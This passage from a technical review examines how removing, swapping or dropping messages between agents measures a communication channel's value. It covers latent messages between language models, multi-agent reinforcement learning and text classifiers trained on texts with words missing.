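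The number of readable answers may affect scores here too. The receiver had at most 2,048 tokens to reason and answer, and the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. A message that made the receiver reason more briefly could therefore raise its score on long problems without giving it any information about them. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues found that LatentMAS used fewer tokens than a single model.

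The split has a more basic weakness, because a swapped message can mislead. Suppose receiving a message has a general effect g, the right content adds c, and wrong content does harm h. Then

swapped − none = g − h

right − swapped = c + h.

The harm h lowers the first difference and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total. The GSM8K result for Qwen3-4B would follow exactly from g = −1.00, c = 0 and h = 5.17. In that case the right message would contribute nothing useful, and the two large opposing effects would both come from confusion caused by another problem's message. The data neither show that this happened nor rule it out. A useless cache like Cheng and colleagues' would help, but on these benchmarks the sender has no private facts to replace.

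Zhang and Emu add a comparison that the other audits lack on these benchmarks. They let the receiver generate its own message through the same channel with matched computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the sender's message scored 2.00 points lower than the self-generated one, with an interval that includes zero. The right content may therefore have helped without a second agent being needed. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the sender's message scored 10.00 points higher, with an interval of 2.50 to 20.00, but that difference is four answers out of 40, from a single run.

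### A wrong message can be worse than none

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave their agents different starting information in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and trained small networks to turn one model's internal state into a message of four vectors and feed it to the other. With communication off, the receiver behaves exactly like the original model.

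The tests used three tasks. In the first, a small model called Tiny-A2D follows chains of facts split between two agents. In the second, one Dream-7B agent knows which of ten slots it needs and the other has the codes for all the slots, so the first has to send a request and the second has to reply. The third uses QASC, a set of science questions with eight options whose answers combine two facts. Each Dream-7B agent received one of the two facts, along with four irrelevant ones. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

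| Task | No message | Right message | Swapped message | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Request and reply | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

On 1,000 QASC questions, the agents scored 8.2 points higher with the right messages than with no messages (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7). They scored 34.0 points lower with swapped messages than with the right ones (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2), which is 25.8 points lower than with no messages. Using the swap to estimate how much the agents would lose without messages would therefore overstate the loss about fourfold.

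The design makes this harm likely. The researchers trained the QASC messages to preserve the letter of the correct answer, and they took each swapped message from a question whose correct answer had a different letter, so a swapped message tends to point to a wrong option. On the chains of facts, by contrast, swapping messages gave about the same score as sending none. How much a swap misleads depends on what the messages contain and on which wrong message the experimenter chooses.

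The swap is still strong evidence that the receiver uses content specific to the question, but weaker evidence that it uses the sender's private fact. Both agents see the question and the options, so the sender could pass on its own guess without using its fact. Some of the 8.2-point gain could also come from training, because the message network trained on 7,134 QASC questions with known answers and the silent receiver had no such training. Replacing the sender's fact with an irrelevant one, while keeping the question the same, would directly test whether the receiver uses the fact.

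On the chains of facts, Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel partly to distinguish right messages from swapped ones, so the 63.6-point difference between those messages partly measures how well that training succeeded. But when the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver chose the new correct answer 72.9% of the time, so the training did more than make it reject mismatched messages. They did not use this objective for the QASC channel. Cheng and colleagues note that Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), also trains its receiver to separate matched from mismatched messages. The released systems that Cheng and colleagues audited had not been trained to pass their test.

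The timing of messages also changes how valuable the channel appears. The main QASC result used four exchanges during denoising. A single message just before the receiver's decision raised accuracy to 87.8%, 15.2 points above silence. On the request-and-reply task, a single late message barely helped, because the other agent needed the request before it could look up the code.

### What each comparison identifies

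The three audits seem to disagree about whether swapping messages matters because they gave their agents different amounts to communicate. Cheng and colleagues found a very large effect when only the sender had the facts and almost none when both agents had the same question. The QASC experiment falls between these cases, since the receiver can often answer with one fact but does better with two. Zhang and Emu studied agents that share all the information, so any benefit from the message must come from the sender's extra processing.

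| Comparison | What it identifies | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Right − no message | Overall effect of adding messages to this model | Answer format, extra computation |
| Right − swapped | Effect of getting this question's message instead of another's | Harm from misleading content |
| Right − useless | Effect of the sender's private facts | The useless message may itself disrupt the answer |
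| Useless − zeroed | Difference that the missing facts can't explain | Either message may disrupt the answer |
| No message − zeroed | Damage from the zeros themselves | Answer format |
| Right − self-generated | Benefit of a separate sender | Unequal computation |

None of these comparisons measures how well two language models could work together if they trained with the channel from the start.

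A further control concerns how many questions a receiver seems to answer correctly only because of a message. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined receivers that could answer alone, with a text message from a helper, or with a C2C cache. Researchers sometimes score such a system by counting a question as correct if any of these routes produces the right answer. An irrelevant message can raise this score, even though a high score can suggest that messages supply knowledge the receiver lacks. For example, if a receiver alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an irrelevant message turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 60% but the combined score is 68%.

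To measure this effect, they gave the receiver a message written for another question, or rotated the order of the answer options. When they matched the number of changed answers, these irrelevant inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the gain from real messages across seven combinations of models and benchmarks. Text messages produced a significantly larger gain than the control in five of the seven, but in only two of six under a stricter match. C2C did not produce a significantly larger gain than the control in any combination with the medium or large models. The large pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the same pair in which Cheng and colleagues could not detect any transfer of the sender's facts.

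## Training agents to expect missing messages

Researchers can also drop some messages during training. Removing the channel in a later test then gives the agents an input they have seen before, and the same network can play with or without the channel. Most of this work aims to help agents cope with unreliable links rather than to measure a channel's value, so few of the experiments include all the comparisons needed to measure it.

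### Message-dropout

*Message-Dropout* adapts dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a network during training. It removes whole messages instead of single numbers. The agents send each other their raw observations and learn by Q-learning, in which a network Q(o, m, a) estimates the return from taking action a after observing o and receiving messages m. Training repeats these steps:

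1. The agents act with all messages present, and each stores what it observed, received, did and earned.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps for each agent.
3. In each stored step, it replaces each teammate's message with zeros with probability p, independently for each teammate. The agent's own observation always stays.
4. It removes the same teammates' messages from the step that followed.
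5. It moves Q(o, m̃, a) towards r + γQ(o′, m̃′, a′). Here m̃ and m̃′ are the messages that remain, r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, and a′ is the action that looks best at the next step with all messages present.

When the agents act, the program multiplies the weights on the messages by 1 − p, which keeps the average input from messages about the same as in training. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary communicating agents, and p = 1 gives agents that never communicate.

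In the pursuit task, six agents on a 15×15 grid or eight on a 17×17 grid try to surround two targets that move at random. Each agent sees three cells in each direction. Over seven training runs, agents trained with a dropout rate p of about 0.2 to 0.3 made more captures than both ordinary communicating agents and agents without communication. With eight agents, the ordinary communicating agents did worse than those without communication. The researchers attribute this to the size of the input, since each agent received 7 × 147 = 1,029 numbers from its teammates and only 147 from its own view. In the eight-agent task, the value of the channel was therefore negative with ordinary training and positive with dropout, although the task and the messages were the same.

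The researchers then cut links between trained agents and replaced the lost messages with zeros. With half of the links cut, the dropout agents beat both other groups. With all links cut, they still beat the ordinary communicating agents but lost to the agents trained without communication. So J(zeroed) was below J(without) for the ordinary agents, and their removal drop overstated the value of the channel, consistent with the 2019 warning. Dropout reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

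A likely reason is that agents hardly ever lost all their incoming messages in training. With six agents and p = 0.2, all five messages disappear in 0.2⁵ of the samples, or 1 in 3,125, and with eight agents, all seven disappear in 1 in 78,125. Even those samples came from situations the agents had reached with their messages intact, because the program removed messages only from the learning updates.

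### A gap in the messages is not silence

Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, dropped messages while the agents were acting. A stationary speaker sees which of five coloured landmarks is the target and sends a message at each of 25 steps. The listener sees the landmarks but relies on the speaker to know which one to approach. In one version, 25% of messages arrived as all zeros.

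The agents still learned an effective policy. When Ahilan and Dayan varied the rate of message loss at test time, the model trained with message loss was "substantially more robust" than the one trained without it. They averaged each result over 5,000 episodes but describe only one model of each kind, so the size of the advantage may differ between training runs.

A listener that receives nothing seems to keep moving the way it was already going. It has no memory, but it observes its own velocity, which usually reflects an earlier message. This works well during a gap, but only if an earlier message arrived. When each message independently has a 25% chance of being lost, all 25 are lost in only about one episode in 10¹⁵, so the listener learned to act between messages rather than without a channel.

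Agents can also cope with some missing messages without any such training. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes robots that trained with every message delivered. At test time, the researchers switched off communication for a set share of the steps, and success declined smoothly as that share rose. Each robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, so it can keep following a plan made with messages after communication stops. In the example shown with communication off for 95% of the steps, only one robot completed the task. A gradual decline under partial loss therefore doesn't show how agents will perform without any messages.

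To make agents familiar with complete silence, training must include whole episodes with the channel switched off. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sets agents the matching goal of handling any level of communication, from none to full, without knowing the level beforehand.

### Classifiers trained on missing words

The clearest evidence of how this training affects later removal tests comes from text classifiers. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) studies tests that remove words to find out which ones a classifier relies on.

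Unlike the usual objection to such tests, theirs is that the model never learned how to respond to the replacement. They argue that the cause of a drop in confidence is clear in a fixed model, because the experimenter replaced the words and the prediction changed. But suppose a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter replaces a word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The classifier's answer then depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. By the same reasoning, two listeners that use real messages identically could have different removal drops.

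Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, and accuracy on one dataset rose slightly.

In return, the classifiers kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy when the researchers removed random words. The choice of filler for the removed words also made almost no difference. In ordinary classifiers, zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than a mask symbol did on one dataset.

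The researchers then searched for the words whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence in its answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words found by a random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers and by 31.6 points in classifiers trained on text with words missing. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort removal scores.

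That is probably part of the explanation, but the new training changed more than the classifiers' familiarity with gaps. Training that often leaves a classifier only a twentieth of the words favors using clues spread across the whole text, so losing some of them may really do less harm. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 24-point difference comes from each cause. Hase and colleagues also caution that their training may not fully remove the influence of the random seed.

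### Speakers change their messages

With two agents, the sender can adapt as well. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained a speaker to describe a photograph in ten symbols so that a listener could pick it from a set of candidates. In one version, the channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" marker half the time. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 candidates at test time, averaged over ten training runs.

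| Symbols masked in training | Candidates in training | Accuracy, nothing masked | Accuracy, half masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 67% | 3% |
| Half | 16 | 55% | 32% |
| None | 1,024 | 99% | 11% |
| Half | 1,024 | 99% | 82% |

Robustness did not visibly lower scores on a clean channel when agents were trained with 1,024 candidates, but it lowered them by 12 points with 16. Vital and colleagues found that the speakers had learned to spread information across the message, so part of it was often enough.

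In the 1,024-candidate versions, masking half of the symbols lowers accuracy by 88 percentage points for ordinary agents and by 17 for agents trained with masking. The channel is equally valuable to both pairs, because without any message either listener could only guess and would be right about 0.1% of the time. The drop is smaller for the agents trained with masking because their code better tolerates missing symbols.

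In *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025) masked or deleted symbols in messages of up to five symbols and found that the messages became no more redundant. At some noise levels, though, the messages became more compositional, meaning that separate parts of a message described separate features of the object. One possible reason for the difference from the photograph game is that Klamra and colleagues penalised longer messages, which discourages repetition, whereas every message in that game had ten symbols.

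Training with one kind of fault may not help with another. Vital and colleagues masked symbols during training, but this gave their agents no extra protection against noise added to the images. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) criticises earlier work on unreliable channels, including message-dropout, as mostly confined to specific scenarios. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) adds that a lost message only withholds information, while a manipulated one misleads the receiver and can distort how it interprets later messages.

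### Agents that learn to send less

*MUTE* begins with agents that have trained for 2 million steps with full communication, and then teaches them to stop sending messages of little value. It estimates the value of a message as

ΔQ = Q(a) − Q(ã),

where Q is the estimated team return, a is the team's actions when the message arrives, and ã is its actions when the other agents choose without that message. A separate network spends 0.5 million steps learning to predict these values. In the last 1.5 million steps, one penalty shrinks low-value messages, while another keeps the agents' estimates of their actions' values close to the original ones.

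These value estimates are a form of test-time removal because the receivers had trained with full communication. If the absence of a useless message confuses a receiver, the message will look valuable and the agents may keep sending it.

The researchers tested the agents after training, with 10% to 100% of their messages dropped. On MMM2, a StarCraft map, the MUTE agents still won about 90% of battles with nearly 80% of messages dropped. Agents trained with MASIA, the fully communicating system that MUTE builds on, lost far more often once more than 20–30% of messages were dropped. The researchers conclude that the messages MUTE keeps are the ones that preserve performance.

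On this map, the result suggests that the few messages the MUTE agents still sent were not essential, which is almost the opposite of the researchers' conclusion. The agents sent only about 2% of possible messages, so dropping 80% of those removed very little, but losing most of them should still have hurt if they had been essential. The hallway game better supports the researchers' conclusion. There, the agents sent about 3% of messages and won almost every game, but their win rate averaged only about 55% across the loss rates, so the few remaining messages did matter.

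Another experiment tested the selection more directly by suppressing messages at random instead of by estimated value. On a different StarCraft map, the win rate was about 50% with random suppression and about 80% with MUTE.

These results don't measure the value of MUTE's channel, because the agents had 2 million steps of full communication in which to learn skills they could keep. The baseline without communication, QMIX, also differs from MUTE in more than the channel.

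### A more cautious agent

Suppose an experimenter switches the channel off in a fraction q of training episodes. Training then favours agents with a high value of

(1 − q)J(on) + qJ(off),

where J(on) and J(off) are the returns of the same agents with and without messages. The two-door task from earlier, where the prize is worth 100 and peeking costs 20, shows what this can do.

If the listener observes whether the channel is working before it decides whether to peek, it can learn both strategies. It follows the message when there is one, earning 100, and otherwise peeks, earning 80. Removing the channel then causes a drop of 20, which is the channel's true value.

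If the agent has to decide whether to peek before it knows whether a message will arrive, never peeking earns 100 with a message and 50 without, while always peeking earns 80 either way. Peeking is better on average when q, the probability that the message is missing, is above 0.4.

| Agents | With messages | Without messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel off in under 40% of training episodes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
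| Channel off in over 40% of training episodes | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Separate agents for each condition | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The listener was trained extensively under both conditions, so neither wrong answer comes from an unfamiliar input. The experimenter's choice of q determines how much the listener hedges against missing messages, and therefore the size of the drop.

In *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), losing messages seemed to help. Jiang trained 25 simulated drones to reach a defended target, gradually raising the share of dropped links during training. In testing, the drones succeeded 35% of the time with no links dropped and 62% of the time with three quarters dropped. Jiang's untested explanation is that the training pushed the drones to commit to decisions based on local information.

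The evidence is weak because there were only five training runs, and their success rates had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each drone also receives the current dropout rate as an input, so the test changed both that input and the messages delivered. Reporting a rate of 75% while delivering every message would separate the two effects. Drones trained without dropped links improved too, from 27% to 35%, and a simple scripted controller succeeded every time.

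For agents trained in both conditions, the drop relates to the value of the channel as follows:

J(on) − J(off) = value of the channel + [J(without) − J(off)] − [J(with) − J(on)].

The first bracket is how far these agents fall short of dedicated silent agents when the channel is off. The second is how far they fall short of ordinary communicating agents when it is on. These errors shift the measured drop in opposite directions, so they can cancel, and the drop can look plausible even when both are large. Measuring them requires separately trained agents of both kinds, so anyone who wants the value of the channel still needs a retrained baseline.

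A positive first bracket could mean that one network lacks the capacity to learn both ways of playing, or that it had too little practice in silence. To tell these apart, an experimenter could first give the mixed agents as many silent episodes as the dedicated baseline had. If a gap remained, the experimenter could then retrain both groups with larger networks. Limited capacity would be the likely cause if the larger networks helped the mixed agents in silence but barely changed the baseline.
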